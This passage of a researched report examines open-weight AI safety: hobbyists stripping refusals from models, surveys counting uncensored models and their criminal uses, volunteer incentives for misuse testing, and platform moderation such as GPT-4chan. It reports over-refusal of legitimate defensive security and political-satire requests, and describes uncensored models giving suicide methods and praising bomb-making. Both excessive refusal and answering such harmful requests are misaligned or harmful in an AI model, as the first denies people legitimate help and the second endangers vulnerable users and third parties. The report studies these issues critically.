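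Filtering also seems to work better for specific knowledge than for general behaviour. When other researchers had removed toxic text from training data, their models sometimes became easier to manipulate. A model needs rare facts to explain how to modify a virus, but it can write an insult without them. O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised the models' scores on the questions instead of lowering them.

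Developers who train a model themselves can therefore leave out an ability they don't want to spread, much as Stallman recommended for ordinary programs. Few volunteers can train their own model, and even EleutherAI relied on donated chips and a government partner.

O'Brien and colleagues published the code and the models, including the unfiltered one, which they considered less capable than models people could already download. As a precaution, they withheld the dataset of filtered training text. Someone could probably use the published code to assemble a similar dataset, but that would take work.

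## Why do hobbyists publish models that no longer refuse requests?

While EleutherAI looked for safeguards that would keep working after a model was published, other volunteers were removing the safeguards that companies had trained into their models. Two of these volunteers publicly explained their reasons. Eric Hartford, a former Microsoft software engineer, made some of the best-known early uncensored models. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote a tool that let people with little expertise make their own.

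In his May 2023 blog post *Uncensored Models*, Hartford gave four reasons for publishing such models. He thought that people of different cultures and politics should each have a model that suits them, that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, and that a program on his own computer should obey him. He also thought that anyone who wants to give a model their own rules needs to start with one that has none. He also mentioned "sexy stories and the lulz", and one reader commented that the grand arguments were cover for wanting erotic role-play. People with frivolous motives can still have good arguments, so the arguments need an answer.

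### A model for every group

Many open chat models of the time were trained on example answers written by ChatGPT. Hartford thought they had picked up its refusals and its American, progressive outlook. "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model," he wrote, listing Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims. He thought each group could build its own model from an uncensored one. Companies often publish an early version of a model that hasn't been trained to refuse or to follow instructions. Hartford's versions could already follow instructions, which saved these groups some work.

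"I do not oppose alignment," he said in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*. He thought the organisation running a service should choose its model's rules, so that a Catholic charity and Planned Parenthood could choose different ones.

A model without refusals isn't necessarily neutral, though. A reader of Hartford's post asked how to recognise biased answers so he could remove them, and whether doing so would just add his own bias. Tests on Chinese models have given conflicting results. In 2024 Willison described Leonard Lin's experiments with Alibaba's Qwen 2, which sometimes repeated the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. Hartford's versions of Qwen 2 seemed largely free of this. But *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), which examines models altered by a newer method, reports that they kept a bias about Taiwan after losing their refusals, and that the bias varied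 with the script used for the question. Hartford had retrained his models on new examples, which can change the content of a model's answers as well as whether it refuses, while removing only the refusals may leave that content unchanged.

### Legitimate requests that models refuse

Hartford's main example was fiction. A novelist may need a character who commits murder or torture, and many models wouldn't help write that character. He also defended erotic role-play, which is legal, and curiosity about how bombs work, which is different from building a bomb.

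There is better evidence of the problem in computer security, where defenders have to discuss attacks to stop them. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from an American college competition in which students protect computer networks from professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests, although every request was for defence. The models refused 43.8% of requests for help securing a system and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software. They refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they were authorised, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Attackers often claim to be authorised too, and the models may have learned to distrust the claim.

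Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals and used software to spot typical phrases, so the exact figures are uncertain. Newer models may also behave differently. But the study supports Hartford's complaint that models turn away people with good reasons to ask.

The study gives less support to Hartford's remedy of removing refusals. The one open-weight model it tested, which still had its original refusals, refused 6.6% of requests, about a third of the rate for the strictest closed model. A student could have avoided many of the refusals by switching to it. Mistaken refusals are a reason to train models to judge requests better, and a model could help with a violent novel while still declining to explain how to make a bomb. Curiosity about bombs is a harder case. Hartford was right that curiosity is legal, but a curious person and a bomber may ask the same question, and a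 model that always answers would answer both.

### "It's my computer"

Hartford's argument from ownership is the closest to free software principles. "It's my computer, it should do what I want," he wrote, comparing a model to his toaster, car, lighter and knife. He didn't want software that argued with him. Like the GNU Project's case for user control, his argument doesn't depend on predicting how much harm will result.

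But owning a computer gives Hartford a reason to alter only his own copy of a model. Publishing the altered model changes what thousands of strangers can do, including to people who never agreed to it. He could reply that other owners deserve the same control and lack the skill to make the change themselves. That is a reasonable argument for sharing, but it depends partly on how sharing affects other people, so the harm they might do with the model counts too.

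Despite his slogan, Hartford called it "unarguably a good thing" for popular chatbots on the web to resist dangerous questions, and said that for general purposes OpenAI's rules were "actually pretty good". He therefore accepted that some answers are harmful, and disagreed mainly about who should withhold them. His solution works when an organisation controls the public's access to the model, but on a home computer the only person who can add rules is the person asking the questions.

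When 404 Media asked one of his models about suicide, the model first gave a warning and a hotline number, but it described methods when the reporter insisted. This leaves users to protect themselves, which a person in crisis is poorly able to do.

Hartford ended his post by telling readers that they were responsible for whatever they did with the models' output, just as they would be with a knife, a car or a lighter. The car is an awkward example, because drivers are responsible for how they drive but governments also require them to pass a test and manufacturers to fit seat belts. It is also hard to hold users responsible for what they do unobserved at home. Blaming the user doesn't settle what the maker should do to prevent harm, which is also the problem with the deepfake developer's comparison to paint.

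### Weidmann and the power of a few companies

In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a 2026 NPR report, Weidmann objected mainly to a "very small set of entities" deciding what was acceptable, which he said created "a stifling intellectual climate". He also feared that letting only powerful people have unrestricted models would "lock in power structure forever".

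The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) provides some evidence for his first worry. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten commercial models from six companies to write satirical poems and protest flyers about governments and their leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about five countries that allow such criticism, including Japan and Chile, and 34% of requests about five countries that punish it, including China and Saudi Arabia. The board sent the requests from Australia, where the criticism was legal.

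Suzor, a board member, cautions in *An Export We Don't Want* that the board doesn't know the cause, and he thinks many of the effects could come from carelessness rather than deliberate censorship. Either way, a handful of companies are limiting political speech in countries whose laws permit it, and most users can't find out why. Weidmann's concern was therefore reasonable. But his tool didn't target political refusals, so someone who uses it to get a poem about a dictator also gets a model that will help with fraud.

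Weidmann knew that criminals used such models and considered this unavoidable with any tool. He compared AI to a search engine, and told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, that removing the refusals "turns a model into an answering machine". A search engine may lead people to the same information, but Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at a research centre supported by the US government, told NPR that some of these models also cheerfully praised the idea of making a bomb. He worried about how this might affect somebody with no other company.

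Weidmann's argument about power is strongest for knowledge and speech, because governments and large companies will have unrestricted models anyway, and a journalist or dissident may be worse off without one. The argument is weaker for hacking, because a small hospital with nobody to run its defences gains little protection from being able to download the same model as its attackers.

### Counting uncensored models

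*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, gives the most detailed count of these models. The company searched Hugging Face for 55 telltale terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results, and 30.3% were rejected as irrelevant. The search found 3,471 original uncensored models published between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 per original. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, and without that producer the average falls to about 1.9.

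10a Labs didn't have people check GPT-5's decisions, so nobody knows how many are wrong. The search also missed models on other sites, and probably models whose descriptions avoided the usual terms.

At least 1,055 accounts produced the original uncensored models, and 61% of these accounts published only one. Another 22 accounts produced 31% of the total. Most producers seem to have tried it once, while a small group did it regularly. Repackaging is even more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the copies. One of the three had converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and the uncensored ones were incidental. People who convert models in bulk may have no opinion about refusals.

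Earlier studies give different totals, mainly because they counted different things. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay" and kept the language models, including repackaged copies. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with a small set of known uncensored models, used software to trace related ones, and included models that had never learned to refuse. Their most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, was an early model that the French company Mistral published without safeguards, so no hobbyist had removed anything from it.

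| Study | What it counted | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | Original models with refusals deliberately removed | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | The same, plus copies, blends and related datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 |
| Sokhansanj | Language models with telltale words, including copies | To September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | Models without effective safeguards, whatever the reason | Published August 2025 | 11,598 |

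The 8,608 uncensored models Sokhansanj counted made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on Hugging Face at the time, although many of the others were never chat models and had no refusals to remove. The uncensored models had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than one popular Qwen model had. Models from five accounts received 60.6% of those downloads. Download counts overstate the number of users, because one person may download the same model several times.

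### Do uncensored models answer everything?

Sokhansanj also tested whether the models behaved as their labels suggested. He gave 20 modified and 5 unmodified models a set of unsafe requests on topics such as fraud, illegal drugs, election disinformation and racist stereotypes. An AI model graded the answers, and he checked some himself. On average, the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%.

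Compliance varied widely among the modified models. The most compliant answered 96% of the requests and the least compliant only 35%, which was lower than the 41% for one of the unmodified models. Model size made little difference. The modified models also complied noticeably less often with requests for racist or sexist material than with requests for help with fraud. Their makers may have cared more about other kinds of request, but this is only a guess.

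Sokhansanj counted partial answers as compliance and didn't test whether anyone could use the answers to commit a crime. He also favoured large, recent models instead of choosing at random. The test shows that most of these models are much more willing to answer, but it doesn't measure how much more harm they enable.

### What happened when it became easier

Removing refusals required some knowledge of how language models work until Weidmann released a tool that automated the process in late 2025. 10a Labs found that volunteers published about 89 new originals a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

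The tool probably explains much of this increase, but not all of it. People used it to make about 54% of new originals in early 2026. If that share applied throughout, people using other methods were still publishing around 155 a month, well above the earlier rate. Some of those models may also have been made with the tool, because 21% of all the originals in the study had no indication of how they were altered. The earlier rate may also be an undercount, since people could have deleted some older models before 10a Labs collected its data.

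Volunteers' beliefs about ownership and free speech are unlikely to have changed much in the single month of this sudden rise, but the effort needed to produce a model that no longer refuses requests fell sharply. Many people must already have been willing to publish one if it was easy enough. Their willingness may have come from conviction, but it wasn't strong enough to make them learn the older methods.

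### How people use them

To learn how people use these models, 10a Labs searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that included an uncensored model, recommended one or used one by default. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning that their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malicious software or otherwise exploiting the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes.

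No application counted as harmless under this scheme, which may be too strict. About 16% of the applications processed documents, and their developers may just have wanted a model that wouldn't stop halfway through a file because of an upsetting passage. Another 16% were security tools, which can help attackers or defenders. The largest group, at 37%, were general chatbots advertised as unrestricted. This doesn't look much like Hartford's plan for groups to add their own rules, although a church or charity that did so might never publish its code.

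Developers seem to have chosen models partly for convenience. Hartford's models powered 30% of the applications, which 10a Labs attributes mainly to the models being easy to get through Ollama, the program for running models at home. New applications also began to multiply in mid-2025 as Ollama's catalogue matured, months before Weidmann's tool appeared.

Some people want these models for crime. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about them on three underground forums, mostly concerning sexual role-play, malicious code and hacking. They also saw experienced users teaching newcomers. They identified 52 websites that ran on uncensored models, and some of these sites offered sexual role-play involving children. The operators were violating the licences of at least 25.5% of the openly published models behind the sites, so the licences had done little to stop them.

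Other evidence is anecdotal. Michigan Public cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives for an attack. It also cites a cybercrime forum where somebody recommended Weidmann's tool to a person planning scam calls. Neither report shows that a crime followed. People have also used ordinary chatbots to plan violence, so refusals wouldn't always have prevented a crime that involved an uncensored model.

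The added risk is probably greatest when a volunteer removes the refusals from a very capable model. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found that GLM 5.3, the model that wrote attacks on Firefox, complied with every harmful request in a test without its safeguards. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks that offering the finished model to everyone still adds to the danger. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make the newer methods possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn" about such models. Hugging Face has removed at least one such model that its maker advertised for attacks.

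Models without safeguards also have legitimate professional uses. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, told NPR that they can help to catch criminals and support security research. Hunter said that police might use one to simulate a terrorist attack. These uses don't require the models to be available to everyone, since a police force could remove the refusals itself or buy access from a supplier who checks its customers. An independent researcher with no budget would find both options harder, and so benefits more from a free download.

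### Who pays for them

Businesses have supported this work from early on. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave Hartford a grant for the computing costs of one of his projects. He told 404 Media that the firm had no control over the work and that its only request was to decide whether he thanked it publicly. The firm described its grants as letting open source developers work without pressure to make money.

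Venice.ai, which sells access to both mainstream and uncensored models, later commissioned an uncensored model from Hartford. According to 10a Labs, volunteers repackaged it 73 times, as they do with hobbyists' models. Venice also sells access to a model altered with Weidmann's tool. The subscription sites that Lin and colleagues studied can also be lucrative. One role-play service reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

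Another company aims at professional customers. Its sales page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists teams that test AI systems for weaknesses, trust and safety departments, researchers, and defence and government contractors as intended customers, but doesn't show who actually buys. The company promises "AI that does what you allow and nothing you don't", because customers can set rules for how their staff use the model. This is close to Hartford's idea of a neutral base. But the company runs the model on its own servers, so it can cut off a customer who misuses it, whereas Hartford can't cut off anyone who has downloaded his.

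## What do volunteers gain by releasing a model, and what does safety work cost them?

Most volunteers never receive a grant like Hartford's, so they must have other reasons for working on models. Researchers have surveyed open source programmers about their motives since the early 2000s. The answers help explain why people will do some jobs without pay and tend to leave others undone.

### Why people work on open source for free

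Lakhani and Wolf (2005), in *Why Hackers Do What They Do*, surveyed 684 developers from 287 projects and asked each to pick up to three reasons for contributing to a project. The most common reason was that the code was intellectually stimulating to write (44.9%), followed by improving their skills (41.3%). About a third contributed because they needed the software for work, and a similar share because they believed source code should be open. Only 11% chose their reputation among other open source developers.

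The survey also found that feeling creative was the strongest predictor of how many hours people worked. Receiving pay and liking the team were each about half as strong, and caring about reputation was about a third as strong. Together, all the factors explained only 18% of the variation in hours.

Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021), in *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, repeated many of the same questions with 242 contributors, whom they recruited mainly through social media and personal contacts. This time people could agree with as many reasons as they liked, which makes the percentages higher. Learning (93%) and fun (91%) were the most common reasons, while 67% mentioned their careers and 28% mentioned pay. Reputation rose from last place to fifth among the reasons that both surveys covered.

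In the newer survey, 80% of respondents agreed that source code should be open. But when Gerosa and colleagues asked an open-ended question about why people kept contributing, only 8.8% gave an ideological reason. Many volunteers may therefore believe in software freedom but keep contributing for other reasons.

Neither survey included questions about preventing misuse, so applying their findings to safety work is partly guesswork. Running the same list of unpleasant requests through every new model is repetitive and teaches a person little after the first few times. Lakhani and Wolf cite psychological research showing that people get bored with tasks well below their skill level. Designing a new test is more creative, so volunteers may prefer inventing safety tools to using them on every release.

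Many contributors also want to help others, and open source projects get plenty of dull work done. But the people they help are usually users or fellow developers, who can thank them. Someone who was spared harassment because a volunteer tested a model will never know, and so can't thank the volunteer.

### Rewards for publishing AI models

The 17 developers interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* gave similar reasons, although many worked for companies or research institutes. They often mentioned recognition. A developer at SCB 10X, a Thai company, said that if a model stays private, "no one will know how good your model is". Academics wanted other researchers to use and cite their work.

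Developers who want their models to be noticed have a good reason to publish quickly. The study cites earlier findings that 1% of the models on Hugging Face receive 99% of the downloads, and that users flock to a new model before leaving for the next one.

For *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 programmers who use them. Publishers said that time pressure and technical complexity left their documentation incomplete. They thought the most useful governance measures would make releasing a model easier, whereas users wanted better documentation and clearer information about what a model was built from. Only 50 of the 697 publishers invited took part, and many were researchers, so the survey provides little evidence about hobbyists in particular.

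*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 18% came with information about bias. Developers may have tested the other models without documenting it, but the next person to use those models can't tell.

### Interviews with 19 hobbyists

*Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) is the most detailed study of how hobbyists weigh these rewards against safety. The researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States who make image models out of personal interest, usually by fine-tuning someone else's. Seventeen had another full-time occupation; one was a physiotherapist, and another was a hair designer who made a model for Afro hairstyles. The other two were freelancers who also built models for clients.

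The interviewers showed the 19 participants a guideline resembling Civitai's safety rules and asked how they would follow it. The guideline prohibited several kinds of model, including ones that depict real people or produce illegal sexual content. All the participants recognised that models for making sexual images of children or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause harm after release.

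Twelve developers wanted platforms to act firmly against seriously harmful models. They expected strict moderation to attract more users in the long run, even if it limited what they could do. Seven objected to strict rules, though they accepted that they should try to prevent explicit harms. Their main worry was that they couldn't honestly promise that a model was safe, because they didn't know everything the original model had learned and couldn't see what people did with their version.

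Some participants had mixed views. A man who made memes of footballers said restrictions made sense for protecting children and preventing hate speech, but he thought a ban on models of real people, which affected his own work, was too restrictive. Another participant said he was responsible for making his model safely, while users were responsible for what they did with it. Unlike the deepfake developer's comparison to paint, this view gives the maker a duty too.

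Several participants already took precautions. They removed training images that appeared to show minors, blurred identifiable details, or tested models with lists of likely requests and forbidden words. After coming across harmful models, one woman began testing other people's models before blending them into her own. But nobody had given participants a procedure or told them how much testing was enough. The man who made football memes said people tend to see this work as time-consuming and optional. Participants also wanted more specific instructions, such as which images they could use for training.

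One engineer said that "ethics are boring" and that people often want sexually or politically offensive images, so creators make models that produce them to get attention. We can't tell from one remark how common this is, but other participants also studied their audience's tastes when deciding what to make.

The 12 to 7 split can't show what most hobbyists think, because all the participants were in the United States and made image models, and people who make abusive models had little reason to come forward. In trial interviews, participants tended to give socially acceptable answers. The interviewers tried to correct for this by first mentioning common public concerns and then asking whether these came up in participants' own work.

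### Safety tools as advertising and protection

Kang and colleagues also showed participants two tools meant to make models more transparent. One was a form for listing a model's sources, training methods and safety checks. The other was a label on each generated image that would link to information about the model that made it.

Participants were interested in both the label and the form, but often for their own reasons. Some saw the label as a logo that would bring them new users as their images spread online. Others hoped the form would set clear limits on use and protect their reputations. One had found people using his model to make pornographic images against his wishes, and several wanted a way to block such users. But participants often trained their models on images copied from the internet without confirming that they had permission, and some preferred not to reveal all their sources.

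Self-interest can make creators more careful. A creator whose name appears on every image has more to lose if somebody uses the model for abuse. One leader of the deepfake project similarly worried about seeing the project's name on a viral video. But creators who mainly want to protect themselves can write a disclaimer, which takes less time than testing and doesn't make the model safer.

### What small communities enforce

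Seventeen of the 19 participants relied heavily on other creators, mostly through private Discord servers where members helped each other fix errors and choose training images. One participant said that with 50 people looking at his work, he had "100 eyes" to find mistakes.

These groups had their own rules, which participants often took more seriously than the platforms' written policies. The groups mostly used these rules to protect creators from each other. A member who copied somebody's model without credit could lose their membership, and one participant said nobody serious about their work would risk this. But the groups didn't strictly enforce rules against models that could produce explicit harms unless the harm affected a member.

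Their feedback sometimes also helped outsiders. The hair designer showed models to his group before promoting them publicly, partly to check whether pictures of Muslim women's hairstyles were religiously appropriate. But four participants worried that relying on a group could make individuals neglect their own responsibility.

Six participants shared some of their work only with small groups they trusted. Counts of public models don't include work held back in this way. Their motives were mixed, since private sharing also protected them from plagiarism and criticism. One man published on Civitai but was still uneasy about reaching a large audience there, because people might question how he had collected his training data.

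### How responsibility thins out along a chain

Uncertainty about where responsibility ends extends beyond hobbyists. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who worked on AI, including seven open source contributors. Participants readily acknowledged that AI could cause harm but usually thought dealing with it was somebody else's job, which Widder and Nafus call dislocated accountability.

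They trace it partly to modularity, the practice of building software from separate parts that programmers can use without knowing how each one works inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but it also encourages people to treat anything outside their own part as outside their responsibility. *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* (Widder, 2023) adds that dividing work this way leaves each person without much of the knowledge needed to judge the risks.

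People at different points in the chain gave different reasons for passing responsibility on. One participant compared his work to making machines that make pipes, which a customer then turns into gun barrels. An engineer who had assembled a translation demo from existing parts didn't take full responsibility for those parts, and he expected the client who used the demo to deal with any bias. A technical lead at a virtual reality company worked much closer to the users, who included defence clients, but he was glad other staff dealt with them.

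Blended models make this worse. Suppose one volunteer publishes a model that draws a realistic likeness of a local politician, and another publishes one that draws nude pictures of imaginary adults. A third volunteer blends them into a model that can make sexual images of the politician, which neither original could do well. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that risks can arise this way when several people's work interacts, without any one decision causing them. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls the outcome a "nobody's fault" environment, in which everyone can plausibly blame someone else.

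The third volunteer may not know what the blend contains. Only 27.9% of the publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey traced a model's ancestry further back than its immediate parent. But this volunteer is the first person who can test the blend, and can do so without knowing its history or controlling its users. Uncertainty about the rest of the chain is a fair reason not to promise that a model is safe, but a poor reason to skip testing it.

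In companies, safety paperwork often went to contractors or low-status staff. One woman felt pigeon-holed into doing "release steps", the administrative work nobody else wanted. A hobbyist has no contractor to give this work to, so it may not get done.

Rather than passing responsibility on, one team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a program for detecting faces into one for identifying people. Others could still add that ability, but it would take more work.

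### What a basic misuse test would cost

Suppose Ana, a hobbyist, has fine-tuned an image model on 1970s fashion photographs. Before publishing it, she wants to know whether it makes nude images of recognisable people or sexualises women when users haven't asked for that. She has five hours of free time a week, the median that Gerosa and colleagues found for open source work. All other figures in this example are invented.

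Ana spends two hours writing 60 requests, some ordinary and some that an abusive user might try. She has the model produce five images for each, 300 in total, which takes 50 minutes while she does something else. Checking each image for six seconds takes half an hour, and recording the results takes an hour and a half. The work takes four hours of her time, or 80% of her free time that week, and she pays $1 for rented computing power.

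She publishes a week late. By then someone else has released a similar model, and she loses a tenth of her audience to it. A shared list of requests, software that picks out the 30 most suspicious images and a standard form for results would have cut her work to 40 minutes and avoided the delay.

| Invented figures | Publish at once | Test alone first | Test with shared tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's time | None | 4 hours | 40 minutes |
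| Computing cost | None | $1 | $1 |
| Downloads in the first month | 2,000 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| Donations | $40 | $36 | $40 |
| Expected income from job offers | $20 | $18 | $20 |

The job offers are worth $20 on average because she has a 5% chance of a $400 commission. Testing alone therefore costs her $7. It also takes up most of her free time for a week, loses her 200 downloads, and gives her nothing in return that her audience can see.

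If the result is bad and she needs another six hours to remove images and retrain the model, the whole process takes ten hours, or two weeks of her free time. A creator who suspects a problem therefore has some incentive not to look for it.

Ana may also lack the skill or legal authority that safety work requires. She can recognise a nude picture, but she may not know which requests abusers use or notice that a face belongs to a real person she has never heard of. In many countries, she can't lawfully try to produce sexual images of children, even to check whether the model makes them. She can leave children out of her own training pictures, but the model she started with may already have been trained on pictures of children.

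Even if none of 300 independent images is harmful, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level (3 ÷ 300 = 0.01). At that rate, 2,000 people making 50 images each would produce about 1,000 harmful images. Several images made from the same request also provide less information than the same number made from different requests.

The test would still catch a model that often goes wrong, which is probably the most useful thing for a hobbyist to know. Testing matters most when fine-tuning gives a model a new ability, such as drawing a particular person, because that raises the marginal risk.

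### What would change the balance?

Shared tools would help most with the time that safety work takes. Kang and colleagues recommend that platforms give creators test requests, checklists and examples of prohibited results, and suggest that creator communities review models together. This fits what participants asked for. But the researchers warn that some creators might use a checklist mainly to look trustworthy, so someone would need to repeat a sample of the tests.

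Volunteers will do repetitive work if a project divides it into small enough pieces. SpeakLeash, which builds Polish language models, has about 100 active members and 3,500 less active ones on Discord. According to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, the SpeakLeash community contributed more than 60,000 responses to surveys assessing toxicity. Answering one question takes much less commitment than running a whole safety test.

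Somebody could also test only the most popular models. If 1% of Hugging Face's roughly 2 million models receive 99% of downloads, about 20,000 models would need testing. At Ana's four hours each, that would take 40 people working full-time for a year (80,000 hours). At 40 minutes each, it would take about seven. A large company could afford either, though more capable models would take longer to test. But this would miss some of the worst models. The models of particular people counted in *Deepfakes on Demand* averaged only about 430 downloads each, and one such model can seriously harm the person it depicts.

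Funders could pay for the work that volunteers don't enjoy. In Lakhani and Wolf's survey, paid contributors spent 17.7 hours a week on open source projects, compared with 11.7 for volunteers. This doesn't prove that pay caused the difference, since many paid contributors could do the work during office hours. But the survey found no sign that pay weakened the link between feeling creative and working longer. Funders could also attach conditions. CoreWeave gave EleutherAI computing power on the condition that it publish the weights, and a grant for training a model could similarly require the volunteer to test it and publish the results.

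Giving developers credit for safety work would cost less than giving them grants. A platform could show test results next to a model's download count, which would give careful creators some of the visibility that Kang and colleagues' participants wanted. *Learning From the Best* (2026) cites a finding that the 1,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face have better documentation than the 1,000 least downloaded. This may be because users prefer carefully made models, but it may also be because well-known companies have larger audiences and more staff to write documentation.

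Legal liability would make careless releases riskier for developers. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented, with the main responsibility staying with the organisation that uses the system. If applied to volunteers, this approach would make someone who advertises a model for undressing real people more responsible than someone who automatically repackages thousands of files.

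But many volunteers are anonymous or couldn't afford to pay damages. Liability could also lead to more disclaimers and private sharing instead of more testing, since Kang and colleagues' participants already used disclaimers and private sharing to limit their exposure. Private sharing limits how many people can misuse a model, but it also makes a harmful model harder for outsiders to discover. Liability would probably work better once a quick standard test existed, because a court could then reasonably ask why a creator hadn't spent 40 minutes running it.

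## What do hosting platforms forbid, and how do volunteers respond?

A hosting platform can delete a volunteer's files in seconds, without proving that anybody broke a licence or even knowing who the volunteer is. Suing an anonymous volunteer is slow and often impossible, so victims, journalists and governments often take their complaints to the platforms. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) describes Hugging Face as a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy because so many people publish and find models there. GitHub used a similar power when it put the deepfake project's page behind a login.

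In late 2023, neither social media rules nor AI rules clearly covered sites where people could upload models, so the companies mostly made up their own. Gorwa and Veale compared eleven of these sites that November. Nine had a content policy, but only two of those policies explicitly went beyond how people used the models and what the models generated.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a picture

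A moderator can look at a picture and decide whether it breaks a rule, but a model is a file of numbers, so the moderator has to run it to see what it produces. The output depends on the request, so a model may produce acceptable results in fifty tests and something illegal in the next.

Some of the problems with hosting a model come from what it has memorised. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, EleutherAI's 2021 language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. They argue that if a model can easily reproduce an illegal text or picture, hosting the model is much like hosting the original. Models can also generate material that was never in the data, such as a person's voice speaking new words or a biography compiled from scattered facts. A platform usually can't see the training data, and even a full inspection wouldn't reveal everything the model might make from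 it.

Models are also tools, so the platform has to guess how strangers will use them. A cruel picture hurts the person it shows and perhaps those who see it, but a model can make any number of pictures, and somebody can connect it to a program that posts them automatically. The same model may have good uses. For example, one that writes racist abuse could help researchers train software to detect it. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* acknowledges a tension between openness and "less risk control".

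### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face had no policy for such cases when it faced its first big controversy. In the summer of 2022, Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is notorious for racism and extremism. He called the result GPT-4chan and used it to post more than 30,000 anonymous messages on the same board before he shut it off. He also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it with one click or try it in their browsers.

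A graduate student tested the model four times, using harmless tweets as prompts. One reply was a racial slur, and another turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Prominent researchers argued that the model had caused harm or was very likely to, that making it talk to people on 4chan was unethical, and that Kilcher had wanted the controversy. Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford University organised a statement condemning Kilcher's actions, and hundreds of researchers signed it. The signatories accepted that there might be good reasons to train a model on toxic text, but not that Kilcher had a good reason to let this one post in public.

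Kilcher called the bot a prank and told The Verge that it had done little harm, because people on that board expect bots and vile language. This is a fair point about the 30,000 messages, since the forum was already full of similar ones. But it doesn't justify publishing the model, which anyone could have used to flood a forum for teenagers or a politician's inbox.

Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that he didn't support the experiment but that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the browser version and one-click deployment. That would have kept the model available to researchers who knew how to run it while deterring the merely curious. The staff eventually blocked access completely. One anonymous user objected that "a model is a tool", much as the deepfake developers had compared their program to paint. But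 the community was divided, since the student who reported the slurs also belonged to it.

### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face later adopted a content policy that emphasises consent. According to Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy*, this means users' consent to what they see and people's consent to how models and other content represent them. The policy forbids sexual content made without explicit consent and any sexual content involving minors. It also forbids models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code.

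ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains that anyone uploading something that could generate material exploiting children or supporting terrorism must first take steps to reduce that risk. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts, and users who disagree can complain by email. It also reserves the right to act case by case against models that don't clearly break a listed rule, though ConductAtlas notes that it gives no criteria for doing so.

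Hobbyists struggle to meet the duty to reduce risk before uploading, since many don't know how to test for misuse and some of the tests would be illegal. They can at least avoid starting from a model with a bad record.

The vague power to act case by case is also useful because volunteers will build things no rule-writer has thought of, as GPT-4chan showed. But if volunteers can't predict what the company will remove, they may hold back harmless models, or decide that the rules are arbitrary and ignore them.

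### Civitai and the payment companies

Civitai, a platform for image models, allowed models of real people until May 2025, when it banned them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Deepfakes on Demand* counted almost 35,000 such models, many of them on Civitai. 404 Media had reported that people used the site to make non-consensual pornography, but its article *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the ban to pressure from payment processors, which handle card payments. A site that sells services to its users can survive bad publicity more easily than the loss of those payments.

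Civitai gave people who had uploaded these models "a short period of time" before it removed the models. Users had started organising an archive on Discord earlier that month, when the company first indicated its rules would change, and they worked faster after the announcement. They downloaded the models and uploaded about 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

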